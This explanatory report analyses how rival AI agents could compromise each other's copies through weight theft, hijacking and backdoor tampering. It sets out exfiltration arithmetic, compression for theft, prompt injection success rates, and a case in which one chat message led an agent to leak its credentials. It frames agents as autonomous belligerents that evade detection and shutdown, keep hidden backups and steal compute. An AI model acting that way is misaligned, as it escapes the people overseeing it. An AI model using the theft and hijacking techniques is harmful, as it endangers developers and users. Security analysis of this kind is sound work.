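# Theft, Hijacking and Tampering: Three Ways to Compromise an AI Agent's Forces

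## What are an AI agent's forces, and how can a rival compromise them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over many steps. The agents discussed here command forces, which consist of running copies of themselves, the computers those copies run on, and any machines or weapons the copies control. A rival can compromise these forces through theft, hijacking or tampering. In theft, the rival copies the file that holds the agent's abilities. In hijacking, it takes command of running copies. In tampering, it secretly corrupts the agent or its inputs, so that the agent fails or misbehaves while its owner still trusts it.

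Suppose agents A and B each run a thousand copies on similar machines. If A steals a copy of B's model file, B still has its thousand copies, and A becomes stronger only if B's model is better than A's or A has idle machines to run it on. If A instead hijacks a hundred of B's copies, A has 1,100 to B's 900 and is stronger immediately. If A plants a fault in all of B's copies, both sides still have a thousand, and A becomes stronger only when the fault takes effect, though until then B is making plans that rely on compromised copies.

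In this example, B is the owner and A is the attacker. Where the evidence concerns people, the owner is the company or state that the agent acts for. The balance of forces is one rival's usable strength compared with the other's.

### What the forces consist of

The file in the example contains the agent's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that encode its abilities. Anyone with access can copy it like any other file, though it is large. The weights of a big openly available model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, while the main program of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, takes up less than 4 megabytes.

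Weights do nothing until a computer runs them. A copy is one running instance of the agent, together with the hardware and access rights it uses. The hardware is mostly specialised processors, and a force able to keep up a serious hacking campaign might need tens to hundreds of high-end ones, such as Nvidia's H100. Access rights are the passwords, keys, accounts and permissions that a copy needs to act on other systems.

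Copies also need a channel for getting orders and sending back reports. The simplest is one central server, which fails if a defender finds it. Copies can instead pass orders to one another, which is slower but harder to disrupt, or decide together by some form of voting. The channel matters most when the agent works inside somebody else's network. The full model is usually too big to smuggle in, so a small program goes in, takes instructions from a model running elsewhere, and stalls if the link breaks.

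Holding a dispersed force together is therefore continuous work. Analysts of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human supervision) divide that work into five core tactics:

1. Establish and maintain infrastructure, meaning the machines, the network and the software that turns a model's outputs into actions.
2. Coordinate, command and control the copies, so that they share what they learn and do not get in each other's way.
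3. Acquire computing power and money, whether by renting, buying, earning or stealing.
4. Evade detection and shutdown, for instance by keeping dormant backups in several places.
5. Adapt and improve, either by changing the software around the model or by training the model further.

These analysts wrote with hackers and defenders in mind, but their list also shows where a rival could strike. An agent that rents its processors depends on a provider who can close the account. An agent that retrains itself in the field gives an attacker a new chance to tamper with it at each update. The fourth tactic creates a dilemma. A backup that can survive the loss of everything else must contain the full weights, so each backup added to protect against destruction gives a rival another place to steal them. A rival that has the weights can also search them for weaknesses and tailor attacks to what it finds.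 An agent could keep its weights in one well-guarded place and have lightweight copies query them remotely, but then a single strike on that place would stop every copy.

### Four methods and four tests

The methods differ in what the attacker gains, what the owner loses, whether the owner notices, and whether anyone can undo the attack. Destruction, which means putting copies or hardware out of action, serves as the baseline.

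| Method | What the attacker gains | What the owner loses | Does the owner notice? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The model's abilities, once it has hardware to run them | Sole possession of the weights; its own forces stay intact | Often not, since nothing goes missing | No; the owner cannot recall a copy |
| Hijacking | Working copies, with their hardware and access, for as long as command lasts | Those same copies | Usually, once they stop obeying | Often, by cancelling access, cutting the channel or restarting; what the copies did in the meantime stands |
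| Tampering | No forces, but a hidden weakness to exploit | Reliability, and good reason to trust the force | Not until the fault shows or an inspection finds it | Yes, if a clean version exists and the owner knows when the fault entered |
| Destruction | Nothing directly; the owner is weaker by comparison | Copies, hardware or both | Almost at once | Copies can restart from saved weights on spare machines; the owner has to replace wrecked hardware |

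Most of these answers follow from the definitions, and nobody has measured them in a conflict between agents. There are also exceptions, since a hijacker might keep its copies doing their ordinary work so the owner notices nothing odd, and a clumsy thief sets off alarms.

Often the question is how long a victim takes to notice a compromise. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert changes to AI systems, describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular American coding agent in 2028. The developer finds out nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work. Restoring clean weights would repair the agent but not the code it had already written. In a separate essay, Banerjee doubts part of this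 scenario, because testing before release would quite plausibly have revealed a fault that appeared in every American codebase.

The fault in that story is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of someone other than the declared owner, and it needs no trigger. Either can be a shared flaw, a weakness in every copy because all copies run the same weights or depend on the same control system.

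Secret loyalty is hard to classify under this scheme, because copies that secretly work for the attacker look much like hijacked ones. The difference is whether the attacker commands the copies. A hijacker gives them orders, which they carry out, whereas a tamperer has altered something beforehand and usually has to wait to see whether it works. Meanwhile, the owner of the tampered copies keeps giving orders and believes that the copies obey them. An attack can also begin as tampering and become hijacking. If a trigger phrase makes a backdoored copy accept the attacker's instructions, that change happens when the phrase arrives.

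### Why a file can be taken without being lost

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for anyone else, and non-rival when it does not. Processors are rival, because a chip running the attacker's copy at full load cannot also run the owner's. Weights are non-rival, so the attacker and the owner can run the same ones at the same time.

Security specialists noticed this peculiarity long before there were weights to steal. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, Parker (1995) describes encountering it when small computers were stolen. The machine was often worth less to the victim than sole possession of the information on it, and the victim lost sole possession even if they had a backup and the thief never opened the files. Parker points out that two people can possess the same authentic information at the same time, which they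 cannot do with an original object.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. An owner loses a file if the thief takes every copy. In one scenario that Parker drew from real cases, burglars with inside help steal a company's master files, then the copies at its backup site, and demand a ransom. A hijacker and an owner can also share hardware for a while. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines use spare capacity, and a careful hijacker could likewise take so little computing power that the use passes for normal load.

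When a thief copies B's weights, B does lose any lead it had from being the only one with that model. B's own forces are unchanged, because the use of weights is non-rival, meaning that the thief can use its copy without stopping B from using the original.

### Where hijacking fits among the usual categories

The standard way to classify attacks in information security is by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that systems and data stay genuine and uncorrupted, and availability means that they work when someone needs them. In *Possession*, a master's thesis on alternatives to this triad, Otto (2025) describes it as still the most widely accepted and applied model. Banerjee and Aarne apply the triad to AI and give an example threat for each property. Stealing weights violates confidentiality, planting a backdoor violates integrity,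 and taking a data centre offline by flooding it with traffic violates availability.

The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability covers theft, tampering and destruction, but it has no separate category for hijacking. Hijacking a copy reduces availability because its owner can no longer use it, but destroying the copy would reduce availability just as much. The triad describes harm to the owner and leaves out the attacker's gain, which matters as much as the owner's loss in a contest between two forces. Confidentiality fits hijacking even less well, since a hijacker can command a copy without reading its weights.

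Of the security terms, integrity violation comes closest to hijacking. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as interference that forces a system to misperform against its objectives and to produce outputs "that align with the adversary's objective". But the definition concerns predictive AI, the kind that classifies images or forecasts a value, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms underneath AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. A hijacker who steals an administrator's password and sends orders through the proper channel has attacked one of those platforms. The weights are unchanged, and each copy still works as its designers intended, but it now serves someone else. For generative AI, according to the OECD's summary, the same taxonomy also covers the misuse of models and the security of agents. Misuse here involves getting round a model's safeguards, which a hijacker may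 not need to do if the copies are supposed to obey whoever controls the channel.

Officials already treat hijacking as a distinct threat. CAISI (2026), the AI centre inside NIST, names both hijacking and backdoor attacks in a request for advice on securing AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to a NIST request on agent security widely agreed that old security principles still apply but need adapting. Hijacking seems to be one of the areas where they need it.

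In the best-known candidate for an adaptation, Parker argued for three further properties: utility, authenticity and possession. Otto gives the definition of possession as the holding, control and ability to use information. The word "control" describes hijacking well, but the rest of the definition describes theft at least as well, and most of Parker's own examples (stolen computers, burgled master files, pirated software) are thefts. Possession therefore puts theft and hijacking under one heading, even though a thief leaves the owner's forces alone and a hijacker takes them over.

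Some practitioners think the added property is unnecessary. In a thread that Caute_cautim started on the forum of ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, one commenter calls Parker's additions duplicative because if someone gets your data, you have lost confidentiality. Parker answered this kind of objection with the example of a thief who steals an encrypted file. The owner no longer has sole possession of the file, but its contents are still secret. The objection is even weaker for hijacking, because the attacker may learn nothing.

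So the "control" half of Parker's category is the half worth keeping. This is clearest with machinery. Boyes and Isbell (2017), in *Code of Practice Cyber Security for Ships*, written for the British government, warn of intruders causing "loss of confidentiality and/or control". A ship can have sound engines and untampered software and still be steered by the wrong person. The Department for Transport's *Cyber Security Code of Practice for Ships* (2023) replaced that code, and its overview describes the aims of cyber security using only the triad.

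A failure of authenticity is one common way for an owner to lose control of copies, as when they accept a forged order as genuine and obey it. Even with authenticity and control added, the scheme counts only what the owner has lost, so what the attacker gains has to be considered separately.

### Retaliation, and the evidence there is

Retaliatory capacity is the force an agent could still use against an attacker after being attacked. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a second strike is the retaliation a state launches with weapons that survived the first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that if each side's weapons can survive the other's first strike, near-certain retaliation deters both from launching one. A counterforce attack aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear weapons themselves. Surviving weapons are not enough if a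 rival can disable the networks that carry the launch order, a possibility that Rodriguez's interview with Sam Winter-Levy also covers. An agent's command channel plays the same role in its forces, so hijacking and tampering can affect its ability to retaliate even when they destroy nothing.

Nobody has observed a war between AI agents, so any statement about how one would go is an inference from several kinds of evidence.

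According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, which shows that tampering can work on existing systems. The report adds that other researchers expect security measures to protect AI systems from tampering well enough. The experiments cannot settle whether security measures will be enough, because the researchers controlled the training, while a real attacker would first have to gain access.

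In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably run by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty targets. Because the agents were the attackers and their targets were human organisations, the case provides little evidence about attacks on agents.

In state operations, the opponent is determined and well funded. Banerjee cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Stuxnet is about the closest publicly known case to tampering with a trusted force. Banerjee also warns that the public record is lopsided, since nobody hears about the most successful sabotage. Counting known cases will therefore tend to understate how often tampering succeeds.

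Nuclear strategy is the main source on retaliation and the risk of war. It consists more of reasoning than of results, because no state has ever launched a nuclear second strike.

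## What does a thief gain from copying an agent's weights, and what does the owner lose?

A thief who copies an agent's weights gets a working model without paying to develop it, and needs only suitable hardware to run it. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The owner's copies keep running after the theft, but the owner loses its lead over the thief and the weights are no longer secret, so a rival can search them for weaknesses.

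### What the file contains and what it lacks

A thief who has a model's weights, a description of its structure and the software to run it can reproduce what the model can do. The weight file does not include the training data or the methods that produced the weights, and a stolen copy has none of the improvements that the owner makes later. A rival that steals agent B's weights and has the processors to run them gets an agent as skilled as B, but it does not get B's access rights, so it cannot log in to the machines that B controls.

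The methods used to build a model, which a thief doesn't get by copying its weights, may be worth more than the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Whoever holds a leading model's weights can run the model at once, or train it a little further for a new purpose, without doing any research. An insight can't be run, but it can improve every model its holder trains from then on.

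Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but the spy's employer could have used it to make each of its later models much more useful, if it had the computing power, data and engineers to train them.

Weights are also easier to contain than insights, because an owner can lock weights up on a few servers, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques that went into them. Still, the difference suggests that stolen weights matter most in a conflict that is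 under way or close, while stolen insights matter most in a long competition to build better agents.

### How well developers guard their weights

The usual yardstick is an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, and proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels as follows:

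1. A system that can probably stop amateurs.
2. One that can probably stop most opportunistic professionals, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
3. One that can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. One that can probably stop most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions.
5. One that could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

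Judging by their public commitments, the better-protected laboratories are at about level three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment at all. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present their research as a step from level three to level four, which implies that level four was still some way off in late 2025. A specification for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), appeared in May 2026, but building a data centre that meets it would take much more work.

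A commitment is weaker evidence than a test, and these commitments concern companies worried about criminals and spies. An agent in conflict with a serious rival would face the kind of attackers that levels four and five are meant to stop. If the rival is an AI agent that hacks better than any intelligence service, even level five may be too low, because RAND defined the levels by what existing institutions can do.

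### The arithmetic of getting the file out

The size of a model's weights gives them some protection. An intruder who has reached them still has to get such a large file out, either by carrying it away on a disk or by sending it over the network without the defenders noticing.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model one version of this problem. The intruder has already taken over a server that answers users' questions. The defenders inspect everything that leaves, so the intruder hides pieces of the file inside ordinary-looking replies to accounts it controls. The time this takes, in days, is

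T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the number of times smaller the thief can make it, E is the number of bits that the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

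T is an exponent in that last expression, so a shorter transfer improves the thief's chances steeply. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), the thief can hide one gigabyte a day, and the defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day. These numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them:

| How much the thief shrinks the file | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
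|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 16 times | 63 | About 53 per cent |
| 100 times | 10 | About 90 per cent |

How easily a thief can copy the weights depends as much on the volume of outgoing traffic as on the size of the file. A service that sends its users only text has little traffic in which to hide the weights, while one that sends pictures, speech or especially video has far more. By the same reasoning, an agent that streams video from machines in the field would be easier to steal from than one that sends short written orders.

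### How small a stolen model can get

Developers already compress models, usually to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the result to run quickly and well straight away. A thief can instead accept a badly damaged file and repair the model later with extra training on their own machines. Brown and colleagues found that allowing for such repair lets models be compressed 10 to 100 times further than standard practice would suggest.

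Their clearest result concerns Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they count as 16-fold compression, and then retrained it on a billion tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process), roughly 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6 per cent. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model made of random numbers, and it did no better than guessing. The retraining therefore could not have supplied the abilities, which must have survived in the compressed file.

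The evidence for higher compression ratios is weaker. For Llama-3-70B, a model nearly fifty times larger, the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals down to a tenth of a bit per parameter, which would be 160-fold compression. But this does not establish that the rebuilt model works as well as the original. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter scored 48.5 per cent on the same exam, compared with 34.0 per cent for a standard method. The team had used much less repair data than before, but the result still does not show that the copy was near-perfect.

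Experiments have demonstrated 16-fold compression of a small model, but 100-fold compression of a leading model is a projection. It may be right, because larger models seemed easier to compress in these experiments. However, the tests measured exam answers and text prediction, and compression might do more harm to an agent that has to work for days without supervision.

### Defences against a slow leak

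The most dependable defence is to limit how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* builds on the same idea with hardware that caps outgoing traffic from the enclosures where the weights are kept, a limit that holds even if every alarm fails.

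Any limit on outgoing data must still let customers' answers through. Text compresses much better than weights, so an owner can compress the answers and set a tighter limit on all outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes this further with a layered design. The strongest model only answers very short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full replies.

Such limits work only while the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, as the SL5 standard acknowledges, and aggressive compression narrows that gap. A cap tight enough to stop a thief would also stop an agent at war from sending backups of its weights over the network.

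Rinberg and colleagues try to detect data that a thief hides in a model's replies. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number, called a seed, that the owner can record. A second, trusted server can then rerun the same question with the same seed and check whether the model would have given that reply. Small differences between machines cause some mismatches even when no data is hidden, so the method estimates how likely each token was if the model was running normally. A thief has to change some tokens to hide data in a reply, and the more data the thief hides, the more the reply departs from what the model would have written.

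On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the information a thief could slip past it to less than 0.5 per cent of what the thief could otherwise send, with false alarms below 1 per cent. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of roughly one.

If the thief first compresses the file by a factor of 16, the 200 days becomes about 12, and a factor of 100 cuts it to two. Combining the two findings this way is crude, since different teams got them on different models, but it suggests that an owner should not plan around 200 days. The check also covers only one route, so it does nothing about a stolen backup or a break-in on the development side, and it works only if the thief hasn't corrupted the checking server too.

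Brown and colleagues compare three defences that alter the weights themselves: making them harder to compress, changing them over time so that they are harder to copy, and planting a watermark that identifies a stolen copy. They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove. A company could use one in court, but a watermark is worth much less to an agent whose rival keeps the stolen model on private machines, because the owner would have to get hold of the copy before it could prove anything.

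### The record of known thefts

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems.

The closest thing to a case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group was behind the first. In the second, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig mentions billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the intruders accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a small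 number of customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists weights among the affected data.

This case falls well short of the theft of a leading agent. Fireworks' customers use the platform to adapt open-source models (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the unfinished weights were probably variants of models that anyone can download. The weights may also have been incidental, since 杨 says the attackers wanted access tokens, which they could resell to people who wanted to use AI models at somebody else's expense. Still, the case shows that weights can be exposed through a supplier's supplier, without any attack on the company that owns them.

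Hugging Face runs the main public library of open models. In July 2026 its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described another intrusion, which came closer to a contest between agents because an autonomous AI agent system carried it out from start to finish. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company did not report any theft of private weights.

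The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a theft may go unnoticed and a victim that does notice has commercial and military reasons to keep quiet.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can get part of a model's ability through distillation, without access to the weights. The rival collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The term also covers using the strong model to grade the weaker one's work during training. Developers routinely and openly use distillation with their own models to make small models better.

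In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional bans, the companies bought access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over many providers. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has made their development much faster and cheaper.

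The official accusation is detailed, but some of the details conflict. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two were released in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list cannot be right as written.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to calling any of this theft. A distiller does not break in or download anything secret, and the model stays a black box to it. Sokhansanj goes through the kinds of property that a distiller might be stealing and finds that none fits well:

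- **Copyright** can protect a model's code, but distillation does not copy the code. The answers have no human author, so the developer does not own them either.
- **Patents** protect particular methods, and imitating a model's answers does not by itself put a patented method to use.
- **Trade secrets** have to be secret, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

On this view, distillers break the law most clearly when they use false accounts and borrowed credentials to get around a ban. Sokhansanj acknowledges a weak point in the trade-secret argument. The case would be different if distillers could get a model's full private reasoning, but in July 2026 Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they could. Two months later the agencies listed extracting step-by-step reasoning among the tactics in use, though they did not say how much of that reasoning was private.

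Distillation, whether or not a court would call it theft, gives a rival less than a stolen copy of the weights does. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. How much rivals gain from distillation is disputed. Sokhansanj points to Anthropic's figures, in which DeepSeek had about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest, so more distillation does not obviously produce a better model. But these figures cover only Anthropic, and the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled models from several American developers.

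Distillation also leaves the owner with more control than theft does. The owner can close suspicious accounts, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that they learn less. Neither is possible once the weights are on a thief's machines. An agent that never answers questions from outsiders also gives a distiller very little to copy.

### What the owner loses

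The owner's first loss is its lead over the thief. If agent B was two years ahead and agent A steals its weights, A now has an equally good model, although B keeps its research methods, data and hardware. How much of its lead B loses depends on what A could do before. If A already had an equally good model, it would gain little from the theft, and B would lose little of its lead.

Keeping weights secret matters even between equals. A rival that can reach B's copies only over a network has to test its attacks on B itself, and B may notice and block them. A rival with the weights can test as many attacks as its computers allow, watch what happens inside the model, and leave no trace on B's systems. The results should carry over well, because a model with the same weights, input and seed should produce very nearly the same output. Rinberg and colleagues' check relies on this regularity. An input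 that makes the thief's copy fail has a good chance of working on every copy that B is running. The thief can also study how its copy behaves under threat, and so learn something about what B might do.

An attack that this search finds may work in the thief's laboratory but fail against B's working copies, which have instructions, memories and tools that the bare file lacks. Other programs may also filter what reaches the copies. B can retrain if it knows about the theft, but otherwise it will go on relying on copies that a rival has studied in detail.

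The best-documented precedent involves hacking tools. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The agency still had its own copies, but the usefulness of one tool, EternalBlue, depended on Microsoft not knowing about a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published the tool a month later. After the fix, EternalBlue worked only against machines without the update.

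There were still many of those. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread, and it disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies. In June EternalBlue helped spread NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that cost companies elsewhere billions of dollars. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

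Theft can weaken the owner's forces when part of their strength depends on surprise. EternalBlue lost most of its value to the NSA after it leaked because its targets could then defend themselves. An agent's general skill would keep its value, because knowing how B writes code does not stop B from writing it. But if B's weights contain knowledge of undisclosed flaws in A's systems, or if B relies on tactics that A has not seen, A can question its stolen copy and prepare. A can also pass the weights on, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue, and B then has to deal with every rival that downloads them.

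Distillation also has a precedent. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using variants of the NSA's tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. A rival may likewise learn an agent's best methods when the agent uses them against it.

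### Does a stolen model go out of date?

The main argument for worrying less is that a stolen model is a snapshot, which soon falls far behind if the thief doesn't improve it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms have been equivalent to about a threefold increase in computing power each year, and the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these amount to a roughly fifteenfold annual increase in what the researchers call effective compute.

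On this argument, slowing a theft is almost as good as preventing it. Rinberg and colleagues make the point about leaks that take months or years, since the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. At the rate above, effective compute at the frontier would grow more than fourfold during a 200-day theft but only by about a tenth during a 12-day theft, so compression weakens this argument too. Effective compute is also an imperfect guide to ability, and a fourfold increase does not make an agent four times as good.

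The argument also assumes that the thief makes no further progress. A thief can train the stolen model further, and if its access to the owner's network lasts, it can steal the next version as well. It can also use the model for AI research and, if the model is good at it, might rediscover some of the methods missing from the file. Analysts at CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, make a similar point about distillation: Chinese developers secure gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up its own development. They note that MiniMax, one of the companies accused of distilling Claude, says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

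How quickly the theft loses its value depends on what the thief wants. In a race to build the best agent over several years, one stolen model is a temporary gain, and RAND's comparison suggests that the owner should worry more about theft of its methods. In a conflict that begins within weeks of the theft, the model is still almost up to date. The thief can use the copy to find weaknesses in the owner's agents for as long as the owner runs the same weights, and perhaps longer if new versions inherit old flaws. An owner that discovers the theft can shorten that period by retraining or replacing its agents, but it has to do so across its whole force, possibly during a crisis.

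## What passes to the attacker when running copies are hijacked, and for how long?

An attacker who hijacks running copies can use them, along with their hardware and access rights, until the owner cuts off the attacker's access or the copies stop running. The attacker can mislead a single copy through the material it reads, take the credentials or control system that direct many copies, or seize the machines the copies run on. The owner normally still has the saved weights, so it can start new copies if it has somewhere to run them.

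| Route to command | What passes to the attacker | What stays with the owner | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a copy through what it reads | One copy's work and access, often for a single task | The command channel, the machines and the other copies | The end of the task, or a reset of the copy |
| Taking credentials or the control system | Every copy that these can direct, and the trust that people and other systems place in those copies | The machines, and usually the power to issue new credentials | Expiry or cancellation of the credentials |
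| Seizing the machines | Processors, attached equipment, and any weights or keys stored there | Copies elsewhere, and the power to cancel the seized machines' access | Recapture, destruction or a remote shutdown |

These are the usual outcomes, and an attacker can turn one kind of command into another. In one 2026 case, a single misleading message yielded credentials for a whole group of agents.

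### Misleading a copy through what it reads

Prompt injection means putting instructions into something an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a chat message, so that the agent acts on them as if its owner had given them. It works because a language model receives its owner's orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to put the owner's orders first, but nothing in the design guarantees that they will.

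An attacker who hijacks a running copy can do only what that copy can do. A copy that is allowed to read mail and make payments can leak the mail and send the money, while one that only summarises reports can do little worse than write a false summary. The attacker also sees little of the result, and often has to write the instructions in advance, wait for the copy to come across them, and hope that it can send something back.

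Injection succeeds far more often when the attacker tries harder. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models. The agent did simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which testers had planted malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new one, which the testers' specialists had designed for the tests, worked 81 per cent of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

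A public competition later that year produced a much lower success rate per attempt, about 3 per cent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fit the same pattern. A single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. So a low success rate per attempt protects an agent only if something stops the attacker from trying again.

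Those figures are at least a year old and newer models may resist attacks better, but researchers' attacks were still succeeding in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which works inside a user's web browser, and the memories that agents keep between tasks.

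Injected instructions can also pass from one agent to another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a demonstration system in which a supervisor agent assigns work to three collaborators. The researchers identified the collaborators and got their own instructions through to them. When they switched on a filter that Amazon supplies for such attacks, it stopped every one. But the filter was tested against only one team's attacks, and the 2025 government tests show how much worse a defence can do against attacks designed to beat it.

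### Taking the system that gives the orders

An attacker who holds the right credentials can command copies without fooling them, because the orders arrive through the channel the owner built the copies to obey. The number of copies the attacker controls depends on how many the credentials cover.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents, and published the research in October 2026 as *AgentCorruption*. The attack began with one chat message to one public agent (Cornelißen, 2026). Each agent on the service ran in its own small, isolated virtual machine and could get temporary credentials from a service inside that machine. The researchers asked a simple test agent to fetch its credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did. The credentials also worked outside the platform, so the researchers could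 use them from their own computer.

What they could do next depended on the agent's role, the set of permissions attached to its credentials. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. It let the researchers:

- list the other agents and download their source code
- call internal agents that nobody had meant to expose
- read users' private conversations
- rewrite conversation histories and long-term memories
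- collect keys to outside services that the agents used.

Besides access to accounts and files, an attacker with these permissions would have had the trust of the people who used the compromised agent, since they would have gone on talking to what looked like their company's familiar assistant.

AWS has since closed most of this route, though it maintains that the research describes "expected and documented" behaviour rather than a vulnerability. According to Zenity's timeline, which Cornelißen sets out, the researchers reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the overly broad role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February AWS changed how newly deployed agents get their credentials, which made the first step of the attack harder. The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations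 or open the store of secrets, and AWS had narrowed other permissions.

Isolating the virtual machines did not limit the damage, because the agents shared a role whose permissions extended beyond any one machine. If the agent had had its own narrow role, the same message would still have led it to give away the same kind of credentials, but the attacker would have compromised only that agent.

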